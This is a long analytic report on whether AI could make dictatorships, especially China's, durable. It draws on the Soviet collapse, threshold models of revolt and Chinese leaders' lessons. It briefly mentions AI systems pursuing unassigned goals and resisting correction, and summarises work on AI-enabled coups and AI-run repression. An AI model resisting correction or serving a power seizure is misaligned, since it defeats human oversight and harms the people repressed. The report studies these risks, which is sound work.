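# AI-enabled authoritarianism and the competition between the United States and China

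## The argument and the terms it uses

AI-enabled authoritarianism is authoritarian rule that relies on artificial intelligence for surveillance, censorship, propaganda, administration or force. Some writers on AI argue that it could make dictatorships last longer than any before. They reason that no dictator has ever been able to police a country alone. He needs soldiers, officials and informers, who sometimes refuse orders, change sides or plot against him, and many dictatorships have ended when they did. If machines take over their work, a dictator may never face this threat.

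The argument is mostly about China, a dictatorship that is also one of the leading developers of AI. One objection is that China's government may not last, since the Soviet Union was also a communist state, with nuclear weapons and an enormous police apparatus, and it collapsed in 1991 without being invaded. The usual reply is that the Soviet case is a poor guide, partly because China's leaders have studied it in order to avoid repeating it. Writers who make this argument tend to conclude that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI.

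### Dictatorships, party-states and breakdown

An authoritarian regime, or dictatorship, is a government that citizens cannot remove through free elections. The term covers monarchies, military juntas and one-man rule as well as communist states. A party-state is a dictatorship in which one party controls the government, the army, the courts and the media, as in the Soviet Union and China. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, defines a totalitarian state as one that enforces the complete subservience of its whole population, and most dictatorships fall well short of that.

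Regime breakdown is the end of a system of rule, which is easy to confuse with the fall of a ruler. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines a regime by the formal or informal rules that determine which group leaders can come from and who has a say in choosing them and making policy. When Islamic extremists killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over. The same group kept governing under the same rules, so the regime survived. In Iran in 1979, clerics replaced the Shah and his courtiers, so the regime broke down even though another dictatorship followed.

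In the decades after the Second World War, only about 45% of leadership changes in dictatorships ended the regime, and more than half of those breakdowns produced a new dictatorship, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Whether AI will keep the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in power is therefore a separate question from whether it will keep a particular leader in office or prevent democracy. The party has stayed in power through several changes of leader since 1949, and if it fell, another dictatorship could replace it.

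In this report, enforcers are the soldiers, police, censors and officials who carry out repression. Defection occurs when enforcers or other members of the elite stop carrying out a ruler's orders or change sides.

### How dictatorships end

Historians and political scientists sort the endings in many ways. For judging what AI might change, six are enough:

- **Popular revolt.** Crowds grow too large to disperse, and the ruler flees or gives in, as in Iran in 1979 and Tunisia in 2011.
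- **Elite split or coup.** People inside the regime remove the ruler or break into rival camps. Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 is an example, though it changed the leader and left Soviet rule intact.
- **Refusal by enforcers.** Soldiers or police will not fire, or officials stop obeying.
- **Economic failure.** Shortages or a slump turn supporters into opponents and leave the ruler with less to pay them.
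- **Failed succession.** A ruler dies or steps down, and the successor cannot hold the system together or does not want to.
- **Foreign defeat or pressure.** Other states destroy the regime, as they did in Germany, Italy and Japan in the 1940s, or squeeze it until it gives way.

Real cases seldom fit under one heading, and Romania in December 1989 fits under at least three. After nearly a decade of severe shortages, riots broke out in the town of Timişoara. The dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them, and the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces in. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest. If any one of these steps had not happened, he might have stayed in power through the winter. AI could matter in large part because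 a tool that blocks a single step, such as the army's refusal, could interrupt the whole sequence.

Svolik tells the Romanian story in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* partly to show how unusual it is. He collected every case between 1946 and 2008 in which a dictator lost power other than by natural death or a constitutional procedure. The manner of exit was clear in 303 cases. Regime insiders removed 205 of these leaders, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the remaining 16. Uprisings and public pressure together account for about a fifth of the cases.

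Since the Cold War, however, coups have accounted for a smaller share of dictators' exits from office and revolts for a larger one. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Foreign Policy Essay*, extended Svolik's data to 2012 and included peaceful exits. Military coups ended almost half of dictators' tenures in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than one in ten in the last decade of the data. The share of dictators who left amid a revolt rose over the same period from 4% to 12%. Democracy followed 45% of exits by revolt, compared with 10% of successful coups. Of the ways dictators lose power, revolt is the one that mass surveillance most plainly threatens. Preventing all revolts would still have left most of history's dictators exposed to removal by their colleagues, but it would have eliminated the kind of exit that most often leads to democracy.

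These are counts of leaders. For regimes, the longest record is *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018), which covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, and sorts their endings into 14 types. Coups are again the most common. Nearly as common is a type missing from the six headings above, in which rulers change the system themselves, for instance by liberalising it or turning a monarchy into a republic. The natural death of a leader is the rarest type, which suggests that a succession seldom ends a regime on its own and matters mainly when it sets off a coup, a revolt or a reform. Similarly, slow growth and low incomes both predict breakdown, but people still have to act to bring the regime down. Low income is especially closely tied to uprisings.

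The guided changes deserve more attention than they get in writing about AI. Better surveillance can protect a ruler from his subjects and perhaps from his generals, but it probably would not protect the regime from a ruler who has decided to reform it.

### The argument in five steps

Its advocates put the argument in different ways, but most versions fit the following form.

1. Past dictatorships ended through popular revolt, elite splits or coups, refusal by enforcers, economic failure, failed succession, or foreign defeat or pressure.
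2. AI can weaken several of these forces.
3. China has the means and the motive to use AI in this way. Its leaders have also studied the Soviet collapse, so that collapse does not show that theirs is coming.
4. A dictatorship that AI had made durable would be a grave harm.
5. It therefore matters which country leads in AI.

Premise 1 is a historical claim, and it is sound except that it omits reform from above. The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2. The word "several" allows a modest reading, in which AI closes off some of the ways dictatorships end and they last longer on average, and an extreme one, in which AI closes off all of them and some dictatorship never ends. Evidence for the modest reading is not yet evidence for the extreme one, though writers on the subject move between them rather easily.

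The half of premise 3 about the Soviet Union, if correct, only removes one reason to expect the CCP to fall. It does not give a reason to expect the CCP to survive, because a government can study a disaster closely and still draw the wrong lesson, or avoid one disaster and run into another.

Few readers will dispute premise 4. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in only four years, and the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century together killed perhaps more than 100 million. If such a regime were durable, its people would also lose any prospect of relief. In the extreme case, called lock-in, nothing could change the regime.

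The step to premise 5 needs a further claim, either that the worst forms of repression require the most capable systems or that the leading country could use its position to restrain the others. Even if the United States stays ahead, China would still have AI, perhaps a year or two less advanced, and a government does not need the world's best model to watch its own citizens. An American lead might therefore protect other countries from China but do little for people living there.

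### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the starkest version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which devotes one chapter to the contest between what he called the free world and the authoritarian powers. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to arrive soon. He argued that a dictator who had it could deploy millions of robotic police, AI systems that assess every citizen for dissent, and near-perfect lie detection. The dictator could also build the army and police to obey one person, with "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions". Past dictatorships were never permanent, Aschenbrenner wrote, but superintelligence could remove basically every historical threat to a dictator's rule.

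He said this would be bad because a permanent dictatorship would stop competition, experiment and the correction of errors. He thought people should rely on these because he did not know what the right values are, and his case did not rest on American values being superior. The rest of the chapter is about winning. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the American technological advantage over Iraq was in 1991, and that a comfortable lead would also give democracies time to make their own systems safe. The chapter's reasoning about dictatorship is thin, since it lists the powers a ruler would gain but mentions coups and rebellions in a single clause and doesn't discuss how either comes about.

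Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the argument more structure in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that today's autocracies can only be so repressive because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, which AI would not have. He has in mind a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works many times faster than a person. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his strong belief that this would exist within a year or two, though in the essay he allows that it could take considerably longer.

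Amodei named four tools that such a system would put in a ruler's hands:

- **Autonomous weapons.** Millions or billions of armed drones under AI control could defeat any army, and could also suppress dissent at home by following every citizen around.
- **Surveillance.** AI could break into computer systems, read the world's electronic communications and make sense of them. It could draw up a list of people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so.
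- **Propaganda.** A personal AI agent that knew someone for years could shape that person's opinions far more effectively than any broadcast.
- **Strategic advice.** AI could plan diplomacy, military strategy and economic policy, and work out how best to use the other three tools. Amodei called this a "virtual Bismarck".

The tools address some of the six endings better than others. Drones would replace soldiers who might refuse orders. Surveillance would catch protest organisers and plotting generals, and propaganda would reduce the number of people who want to protest. Strategic advice might help a ruler avoid the blunders that lead to slumps and lost wars, but only if he follows it. None of the tools deals with a ruler's death, or with a successor who wants to govern differently.

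Amodei ranks China's ruling party first among the actors he worries about, because China combines skill in AI with an autocratic government and an existing high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, because AI tools that need so few operators could bypass the safeguards that keep armies and intelligence agencies from turning on their own citizens. Undemocratic countries that host large datacenters come third, followed by AI companies, presumably including his own.

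Amodei also considered the hope that countries could defend themselves with drones, cyberdefence and ways of immunising people against propaganda. He replied that these defences will work only with AI as powerful as the attacker's, and that such a balance of power may not last, because each generation of AI helps to build the next and a leader could pull away. His first recommendation is therefore to sell China no advanced chips, chipmaking tools or datacenters. Yet he conceded that even with a stable balance, the world could divide into spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each power unable to conquer the others but able to repress its own people. This is a problem for premise 5, because the danger inside China could remain even if the United States won the race outright. He argued that a coalition of democracies with a commanding lead could contain autocracies and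 limit what they do with AI, but he said little about how it would limit what a nuclear-armed state does to its own citizens.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, so Amodei's conclusions suit his company. This is a good reason to look for evidence about dictatorships from people who study them and don't sell AI, though it doesn't show that his conclusions are wrong.

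80,000 Hours came to the question through an interest in whatever could ruin the long-term future. Its article attributes the end of past totalitarian regimes to external competition, internal resistance and the "succession problem", and considers how AI might help a regime overcome each of them. Amodei's list omits succession. A dictator could leave instructions to an AI system that controls the army and the police, and because the system need not age or change its goals, it could carry them out long after the dictator's death.

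The organisation nonetheless thought the outcome unlikely, and a rough calculation put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. *Why Orwell would hate AI*, an 80,000 Hours newsletter on the article, gave a figure of much less than 1% and noted that others had gone as high as 5%. These estimates concern a regime that dominates much of the world and then lasts for millennia or for ever, which requires several improbable things to happen in a row. They do not measure the chance that AI keeps one existing party in power in one country for an extra fifty years, which is surely a good deal higher. *Extreme power concentration*, a later 80,000 Hours profile by Rose Hadshar, covers seizures of power by any small group, and the organisation ranked this broader problem among the most pressing in the world.

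### A distinct danger

Much of the public discussion of AI risk is about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them and resist correction. Researchers call preventing this "alignment". The danger of AI-enabled dictatorship is different because it can arise even when AI obeys its operators perfectly. A robot police force that does exactly what the interior minister orders is aligned in a narrow sense, but it would be catastrophic for anyone the minister wants to persecute.

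*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, makes this point about seizures of power in general. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. AI workers loyal to one person would end that dependence. Forethought argues that the risk exists whether or not alignment succeeds. If it succeeds, someone can align the systems to himself rather than to the public good. If it fails without anyone noticing, he may still try to seize power, and rule until the systems turn on him too. One might go further and say that progress on alignment makes this danger worse, since a cautious dictator would not hand his army to software he could not trust.

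AI-enabled authoritarianism is also distinct from war. A government can use AI against its own population without attacking another country, and nuclear deterrence, which guards against invasion, does not protect people from their own state. With terrorist misuse of AI, the fear is that individuals or small groups will do the harm, for example with a biological weapon. Governments of every kind would like to stop them, but have no comparable common interest when a government is itself the danger. Amodei, who is generally sceptical about international agreements on AI, thought biological weapons might be an exception because dictatorships do not want such attacks either.

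Reducing one danger can increase another. Worldwide monitoring might catch terrorists and reckless AI developers, but 80,000 Hours warned that the institutions built for it could be used to run a global dictatorship. Racing to stay ahead of China might limit the spread of authoritarian power, but Aschenbrenner himself feared that with a lead of only two months, nobody would stop to make the systems safe.

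### The earlier hope about the internet

Not long ago, many people expected digital technology to have the reverse effect. The political scientist Ian Bremmer recalled that hope in *Can democracy survive AI?*, a 2025 column in the Oman Observer. Early enthusiasts thought the internet would free individuals from ignorance and tyranny, and for a while events seemed to support them. Two decades ago, Bremmer drew a "J-curve" relating a country's openness to its stability. Closed dictatorships, at the short left end of the J, are fairly stable, and mature democracies, at the top of the long right arm, are more so. The half-open countries in between are the least stable. When Bremmer drew the curve, cheap communication favoured citizens and open systems.

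Bremmer argues that a decentralising technology then became a centralising one. Large collections of data, and algorithms that track and nudge their users, gave power to the states and companies that held the most data. He expects AI to centralise power further. At first, both tightly closed and very open societies may become more fragile. Later, if a few actors control the best models, closed systems could become the stable ones.

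Kendall-Taylor and Frantz changed their emphasis in a similar way. In 2014 they wrote that social media had almost certainly fuelled the rise in revolts by letting people show their discontent and find others who shared it, though they added that dictators could use it to track opponents. Some years later, writing with Joseph Wright, they emphasized how digital tools help dictators. According to figures Democracy Digest reported from that later article, the typical dictatorship between 1946 and 2000 had ruled for about ten years, compared with nearly 25 since 2000. Digital tools spread during the same years, but other things changed too. Military regimes, the kind most prone to coups, had become much rarer after the Cold War, and that alone would raise the average.

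This history is a reason for some caution about premise 2. Intelligent people were confident about what a new technology would do to dictatorships and had real cases to point to, but they were proved wrong within about fifteen years. Bremmer observes that printing, railways and broadcasting each unsettled politics until new institutions restored a balance. He also includes the fall of the Soviet Union in the liberalisation that new communications helped along, but the chronology does not fit, since hardly anyone in the Soviet Union had used the internet by 1991.

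## How communist rule ended in the Soviet Union

In March 1985 the Soviet Communist Party controlled the government, army, courts and press of a nuclear superpower and faced no organised opposition. By the end of 1991 the party had lost power and the country had broken into fifteen states. The political scientist Mark Beissinger judged in *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* that nearly all Western experts, if polled in 1987, would have called the break-up highly unlikely, if not impossible.

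### A stagnant economy

By Western estimates, the Soviet economy grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s but only about 2% a year in the early 1980s. Part of the problem was that planners rewarded managers for quantity. The historian Stephen Kotkin, who lived in the steel town of Magnitogorsk in the 1980s, told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Stephen Kotkin on Stalin, Power, and the Art of Biography* that managers at the steel plant left its pollution controls off because they lowered output, and with it everyone's bonuses. The air was orange. Residents asked Kotkin for medicines and children's clothes they could not find in the shops.

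Soviet leaders knew they had a problem, and in 1965 they tried giving factories some market incentives, with little success. In 1968, communist reformers in Czechoslovakia relaxed censorship and allowed open political debate in what became known as the Prague Spring, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent in tanks to end it. Kotkin told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Stephen Kotkin — How Stalin became the most powerful dictator in history*, that the Prague Spring scared Soviet leaders off reform and that they put their hopes in computerised planning instead.

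The Soviet economy was stagnant in 1985 but not collapsing, and the worst of the crisis came after reform began. Russian Life (2016) estimated that under Mikhail Gorbachev output fell by roughly 10% and prices rose by more than half.

### Gorbachev's opening

Gorbachev became general secretary of the party in March 1985, at 54, after three elderly leaders had died in under three years. He wanted to revive the system, and he came to think that officials would block any economic reform unless the public could criticise them. In late 1986 he began the policy of *glasnost*, or openness, which loosened censorship.

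At first the change stayed inside official institutions such as newspapers, cinemas and government offices. *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism* (Beissinger, 2009) reports that by the spring of 1987 small groups were testing how much the state would tolerate in the street. They included hippies, ecologists, Crimean Tatars and Jews whom the state had refused permission to emigrate. In March 1989 the country held its first competitive national elections in more than seventy years, and a number of senior party officials lost. A year later the legislature ended the party's legal monopoly on power by removing the article of the constitution that guaranteed its leading role.

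Gorbachev had not set out to do this. "We talked not about revolution, but about improving the system," he recalled in his memoirs.

### Eastern Europe in 1989

The communist governments of Eastern Europe had depended on Soviet force. When 500,000 East Germans rose against their government in June 1953, Soviet tanks put down the revolt, and East Germany had no more mass demonstrations for 36 years. Soviet troops also crushed a Hungarian revolution in 1956. But in late 1988 Gorbachev disavowed the Brezhnev doctrine, under which Moscow claimed the right to intervene wherever an allied communist government was in danger.

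Communist governments in Eastern Europe fell within about a year. The Polish opposition movement Solidarity won a partly free election on 4 June 1989, and Hungary's communists opened talks with their opponents later that month. The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November. In Prague, a general strike at the end of that month forced the Communist Party to give up its monopoly on power, and Nicolae Ceauşescu fell from power in Romania in December. Soviet troops stayed in their barracks throughout. People in the Soviet republics could see that Moscow had let its allies go, and some hoped their own republics could break away too.

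### The republics, the coup and the dissolution

On paper, the Soviet Union was a voluntary federation of fifteen republics, each with its own government and the right to secede. These rights had meant nothing because a single disciplined party ran every republic. Kotkin told the journalist Jordan Schneider in *Kotkin on China* that once the party disintegrated, only the formal federation remained, and its republics could leave.

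The Baltic republics, which Stalin had annexed in 1940, were the first to move toward independence. Estonia declared in November 1988 that its laws overrode Soviet ones, and Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. On 12 June 1990 Russia, the largest republic and the core of the state, declared its sovereignty. Exactly a year later Russians elected Boris Yeltsin as their president. Gorbachev had never faced a popular election for his post, so Yeltsin had the better claim to represent voters.

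Gorbachev did use force at times. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 civilians in the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius, but he denied ordering the assault and did not follow it up. Instead he negotiated a new treaty that would have handed much of Moscow's power to the republics. They were due to begin signing it on 20 August.

Two days before the signing, officials flew to Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea to demand that he declare a state of emergency. He refused, and they put him under house arrest. Svetlana Savranskaya's *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later* (2011) recounts that on the morning of 19 August, state television replaced its programmes with *Swan Lake* and announced that Gorbachev was ill and that a committee had taken charge. Its leaders included the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, and the minister of defence. Yeltsin climbed on to an armoured vehicle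 outside the Russian parliament and called for resistance, and by 21 August the coup was over.

The plotters had wanted to save the Union, but their coup led to its collapse. According to the National Security Archive (2016), a research institute in Washington, the failed coup humiliated Gorbachev, discredited the security services and made Yeltsin a hero. *The August 1991 Coup and Its Impact on Soviet Politics* treats the dissolution as the direct result of changes that the coup set in motion. Through the autumn Gorbachev pleaded with the republics' leaders to keep some kind of union. On 1 December more than 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to replace the Soviet Union with a loose Commonwealth of Independent States, and on 25 December Gorbachev resigned.

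### What historians blame

According to an essay on 1989 in The New York Review of Books, Poles and Catholics like to credit the Polish pope, while Germans and Hungarians single out the Hungarian reformers who opened the border with the West. Historians of the Soviet Union similarly disagree about the causes of its collapse, though more of their disagreement is about emphasis than it first appears.

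The economy explains why the leadership wanted change, but it explains much less about why the regime fell, because other communist governments survived worse economic trouble. The governments of China, North Korea, Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Cuba all survived these years, though Beissinger points out that their economies were just as irrational and their officials just as corrupt. Soviet protesters were also surprisingly uninterested in living standards, even though these were falling steeply. Demonstrations about economic demands drew far smaller crowds than those about national demands.

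Military spending probably mattered most as one of Gorbachev's reasons for seeking better relations with the West and loosening his hold on Eastern Europe. Western estimates often put it at 15% of Soviet output or more, against about 6% in the United States. The burden had been heavy for decades, so it cannot easily account for the timing of the collapse, though it is a popular explanation in the United States among people who think that President Ronald Reagan's arms build-up won the Cold War. The transcripts that the National Security Archive published show that American policy throughout 1991 was to support Gorbachev and hold the Union together, not to break it up, for fear of what one official called "Yugoslavia with nuclear weapons".

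Beissinger argues that nationalism explains the collapse, and he has unusually good data on thousands of demonstrations from the *glasnost* years. Demonstrations with nationalist demands but no democratic ones were almost three times as frequent as those with democratic demands but no nationalist ones, and drew ten times as many people. Central Asia offers a rough test of his view. It had the same party and the same failing economy as the rest of the country, but little nationalist protest, and its communist elites mostly kept power after the Soviet state disappeared. Nursultan Nazarbayev, the party chief in Kazakhstan, remained its president until 2019. Darden and Grzymala-Busse, in *The Great Divide*, found that across the communist world in 1989–91, communist parties and leaders left office in only about half the cases.

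Beissinger does not think that nationalism caused the collapse by itself, and he agrees that the national movements could never have formed without *glasnost*. His chief explanation for the six survivors is that none of them attempted a political opening like Gorbachev's. If he is right, the collapse depended heavily on Gorbachev's choices and the ideas behind them. Gorbachev seems to have sincerely believed that communism could be humane and that people would freely choose it, which made him more dangerous to the system than a more cynical leader would have been.

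### Kotkin's bank run

Kotkin thinks that Gorbachev's project was impossible from the start. He says a Leninist party, meaning one built like Lenin's to hold a monopoly on power, cannot be half open, just as nobody can be half pregnant. If the leaders permit debate inside the party, someone soon says that he would prefer a different party. The leaders must then either silence him, which ends the reform, or let him continue, which ends the monopoly. Kotkin calls this the lack of a "political-reform equilibrium", and he cites Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the Soviet Union under Gorbachev. Brezhnev reached the same conclusion during the Prague Spring, when he told his colleagues that reform was counter-revolution.

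Three cases are a small sample, and Soviet military intervention cut two of them short. Nobody knows how the Czechoslovak reforms would have turned out if Brezhnev had not intervened. The mechanism is still plausible, and no ruling communist party has yet allowed free political competition and kept its monopoly on power.

Kotkin also disputes the idea that dissidents brought communism down. *Uncivil Society*, which he wrote with Gross, argues that there was barely any opposition outside Poland, where Solidarity had 10 million members. At the start of 1989 the Czechoslovak security service counted no more than 500 active dissidents, with a core of about 60. By 19 November 200,000 people were on Wenceslas Square in Prague, and eight days later about a million went on strike, which was more than 60 people could have organised.

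The establishment consisted of party officials, officers, policemen and managers, who with their families made up perhaps 5–7% of the population. They had gone to the same schools, holidayed at the same resorts, and controlled all the property. Kotkin and Gross call them the "uncivil society" and say that they destroyed their own system. The establishment borrowed from Western banks to buy consumer goods, could not repay, and borrowed more. Because it had banned every outlet for complaint, a strike over meat prices or a quarrel about a play could become a crisis of the state. Some of its members had stopped caring whether the system survived. In Hungary, a number of officials preferred to become owners of the assets they had been managing.

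*The Nation's History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* argues the opposite, crediting the marches in Hungary, the strikes in Poland and the student protests in Prague. It has a point about Poland, and the crowds mattered everywhere, since an establishment that nobody challenges can decay for a very long time without collapsing. But there were few organisers, which makes it hard to explain the collapse by activism alone and suggests that rulers can't rely on locking up dissidents to stay safe.

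The last part of Kotkin's account concerns enforcers. He argues that a dictator's power consists of other people's willingness to carry out orders, so it can fail the way a bank does. A bank may look solid, but it cannot pay all its depositors at once, and it fails if enough of them suspect this on the same day and rush to withdraw their money. Kotkin's example of a ruler losing power this way is the Russian revolution of February 1917. The tsar's secret police were too few to control the capital, so the government told soldiers to shoot workers who were marching for bread. The soldiers were peasants, as many of the workers had recently been. The soldiers decided not to shoot, and the monarchy fell within days.

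Such runs are rare because officials can't safely talk to each other. Kotkin gives the hypothetical example of one of Stalin's functionaries telling another that the leader must go. The second man may agree, but he reports the conversation because Stalin might have sent the first to test him. Between 1923 and 1928 Stalin offered to resign six times. His colleagues begged him to stay, and within ten years he had killed nearly all of them.

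Kotkin believes that a loss of legitimacy finally triggers defection, since people will not kill or die for something they have stopped believing in. This is the weakest part of the theory. We usually learn that a regime had lost its legitimacy when its soldiers refuse to shoot, so the explanation can easily become circular. The bank-run mechanism can also work without a loss of legitimacy. A soldier who believes in nothing may still refuse if he expects everyone else to, because he will not want to be the last man defending a government that is about to fall.

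### Why nobody saw it coming

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) developed a theory of such surprises shortly before the events in Eastern Europe. He started from three revolutions that had astonished everyone involved. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. In December 1978, shortly before Ayatollah Khomeini took power in Iran, his aides were still looking for a country that would admit him when his French visa expired.

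Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, which means publicly supporting a regime that one privately opposes. In his model, each person has a private view *x* between 0 (wholly for the government) and 1 (wholly for the opposition), and must back one side in public. If *S* is the share of people he expects to back the opposition, he compares two sums:

- Backing the government is worth *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).
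- Backing the opposition is worth *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*).

The first term in each sum is the social reward for joining that side, less any punishment, and it grows with the side's size. The second is the comfort of being honest, which grows as a person's public stand gets closer to his private view. The sums leave out any benefit from a change of government, because one person's choice will hardly affect whether it happens. Everyone therefore has a tipping point, a value of *S* above which he will change sides, and the people who hate the regime most have the lowest tipping points.

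*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) had already shown how much can depend on the exact spread of these tipping points, or thresholds. Suppose, in a smaller version of the paper's hundred-person example, that the first of ten people will protest even if nobody else does, the second once one other person does, the third once two others do, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Once the first person protests, the second joins, then the third, and soon all ten are protesting.

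If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes, the first person still goes out to protest. Everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters, so he stands alone until the police take him away.

The average threshold in the two groups differs by only a tenth of a point, 4.5 against 4.6. Even a poll that everyone answered honestly would barely have distinguished them, yet one group produces a revolution and the other a single protester. Real observers have much less to go on, because people in a dictatorship hide their thresholds from the police, foreign intelligence agencies and one another. Some may not know their own until the moment comes to act. After a revolution, people talk freely about how much they hated the old regime, and historians find so many grievances that its fall looks inevitable.

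The theory does not imply that every quiet dictatorship is about to fall. In some of Kuran's examples, no shock to people's expectations, however large, could start a revolution, because too few people want one. In another, a fifth of the population is as hostile to the government as possible, yet nobody revolts. All these societies look equally calm from outside. Kuran's theory can therefore explain why we fail to predict revolutions, but it does not help us predict them better.

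*Now out of Never*, Kuran's later article, applied the theory to Eastern Europe, where it fits well, but it fits the Soviet republics less well. Beissinger reports that before *glasnost* even most dissidents could not imagine the end of the Soviet state, and that people in the Baltic republics regarded Soviet rule as a fact of life. Many of those who later marched for independence may have come to want it by watching others march, rather than having hidden the wish all along. If so, a government that could read every mind in 1986 would not have found the movement that later broke up the country.

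These chains may also be less delicate than Granovetter's model suggests. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) reran the model with people who occasionally act on impulse, joining too early or dropping out for no reason. A little of this randomness made the outcome less sensitive to a single missing link. In the group of ten, one person joining by accident is enough to close the gap. The effects grew stronger in larger groups. Randomness could even start a protest where nobody was willing to go first, so a regime that relies on nobody making the first move is taking a risk.

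### Leipzig, Moscow and Beijing

Soldiers and policemen have thresholds too, and in three cities between 1989 and 1991 communist governments came close to finding out what they were.

In Leipzig, East Germans had been demonstrating every Monday since 25 September 1989. On 9 October about 70,000 people came, although the authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen and many people expected a massacre. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* stresses that no group had organised the crowd and that the government did not try to break it up. Local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm, and no order to attack came from Berlin. By 6 November the Monday crowd had passed 300,000, according to Lohmann in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*. The authorities held back mainly because the leaders lost their nerve, knowing that Soviet tanks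 would not support them this time, although people often remember Leipzig as a case of troops refusing to fire.

Moscow in August 1991 is a better example of troops refusing orders. The plotters sent tanks into the city, and demonstrators surrounded them outside the parliament. Some crews went over to Yeltsin, and officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the building. Savranskaya considers the army's role decisive because key units disobeyed their orders and sided with the democrats. *Teaching American History's The Collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991* adds that the plotters had never secured the military's support. The plotters were hesitant, and soldiers who doubted them could instead obey Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of Russia two months earlier.

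Something similar nearly happened in Beijing. The Chinese leadership declared martial law on 20 May 1989, after weeks of protest in and around Tiananmen Square, and crowds stopped the first troops on the roads into the city. Xu Qinxian, the general commanding the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men in, but his refusal did not spread. The leadership removed him, later sent him to prison, and brought in units from several other armies. On the night of 3 June they fought their way to the square, firing on crowds and killing hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

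The protesters in Beijing were at least as popular in their city as those in Leipzig, so public sympathy doesn't explain why the two protests ended differently. Deng Xiaoping, who had the final say in Beijing, wanted the square cleared and had enough standing with the army to insist on it. Zhao Ziyang, the party chief who opposed martial law, had already lost his power and had no troops of his own. Deng also had time to replace the people who would not obey. In the example of the group of ten, this was like removing the second protester before the third could see him.

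### What would have had to differ

It is easiest to imagine Soviet rule surviving if the party had chosen someone else as leader in 1985. A cautious leader would have inherited the same poor economy, and the fall in oil prices in 1986 would have hurt him too. But Kotkin (2026), in *The Weakness of the Strongmen*, argues that dictatorships can survive with little or no growth as long as they have enough cash and large enough security forces to suppress opposition. The Soviet Union had ample security forces in 1985. It might have lasted another decade or several, growing poorer each year, and it is hard to say what would have ended it.

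By 1989, keeping the Communist Party in power would have been much harder. Gorbachev would have had to abandon his reforms, restore censorship and suppress national movements in several republics at once, probably killing many people. The army might well have obeyed him if he had done this early and without wavering, but he was unwilling to try.

The plotters of the August 1991 coup could have taken the Russian parliament and arrested Yeltsin if their troops had obeyed, and machines in place of soldiers might have done it for them. They would then have held Moscow, but they would still have faced falling output, Baltic republics determined to leave and a party that few people still believed in. Machines would have made less difference in the years before, because Gorbachev, who had the authority to order a crackdown, mostly chose not to. Even after the coup, some form of union might have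 survived, but by then the republics would not have accepted a communist one. Lewis Siegelbaum, in *The End of the Soviet Union*, sees nothing inevitable in the decision to replace the Soviet Union with the Commonwealth of Independent States.

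## What China's leaders concluded from the Soviet collapse

China's leaders began drawing lessons from the crisis of European communism before the Soviet Union ended, and they still do. In *You Can Get Here from There*, China Heritage's reprint of part of Schneider's interview with Kotkin, Kotkin says that the biggest subject at the Central Party School, where the Chinese Communist Party trains its senior officials, is how to avoid a Soviet collapse. But the party's explanation of that collapse has changed a great deal over the years, and it has usually suited what the leader at the time wanted to do.

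### Deng, Jiang and the case for growth

According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Analyses of Soviet Failure*, the official magazine Beijing Review covered Gorbachev's early years in power with some optimism, which began to fade after Li Peng became China's premier in April 1988. But Jie Li reports in *Chinese Debates Concerning the Causes for the Collapse of the Soviet Union* that many Chinese academics were suspicious of Gorbachev from the start.

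In November 1989, five months after the killings in Beijing and while communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe, Deng Xiaoping accused the West of staging "a third world war without gunsmoke". He meant what Chinese officials call peaceful evolution, a supposed Western strategy to turn communist countries capitalist through ideas, trade and personal contacts. In *Learning from the Soviet Collapse*, Jonathon Sine quotes the remark as evidence that the party's suspicion of the West long predates Xi Jinping, who became its leader in 2012.

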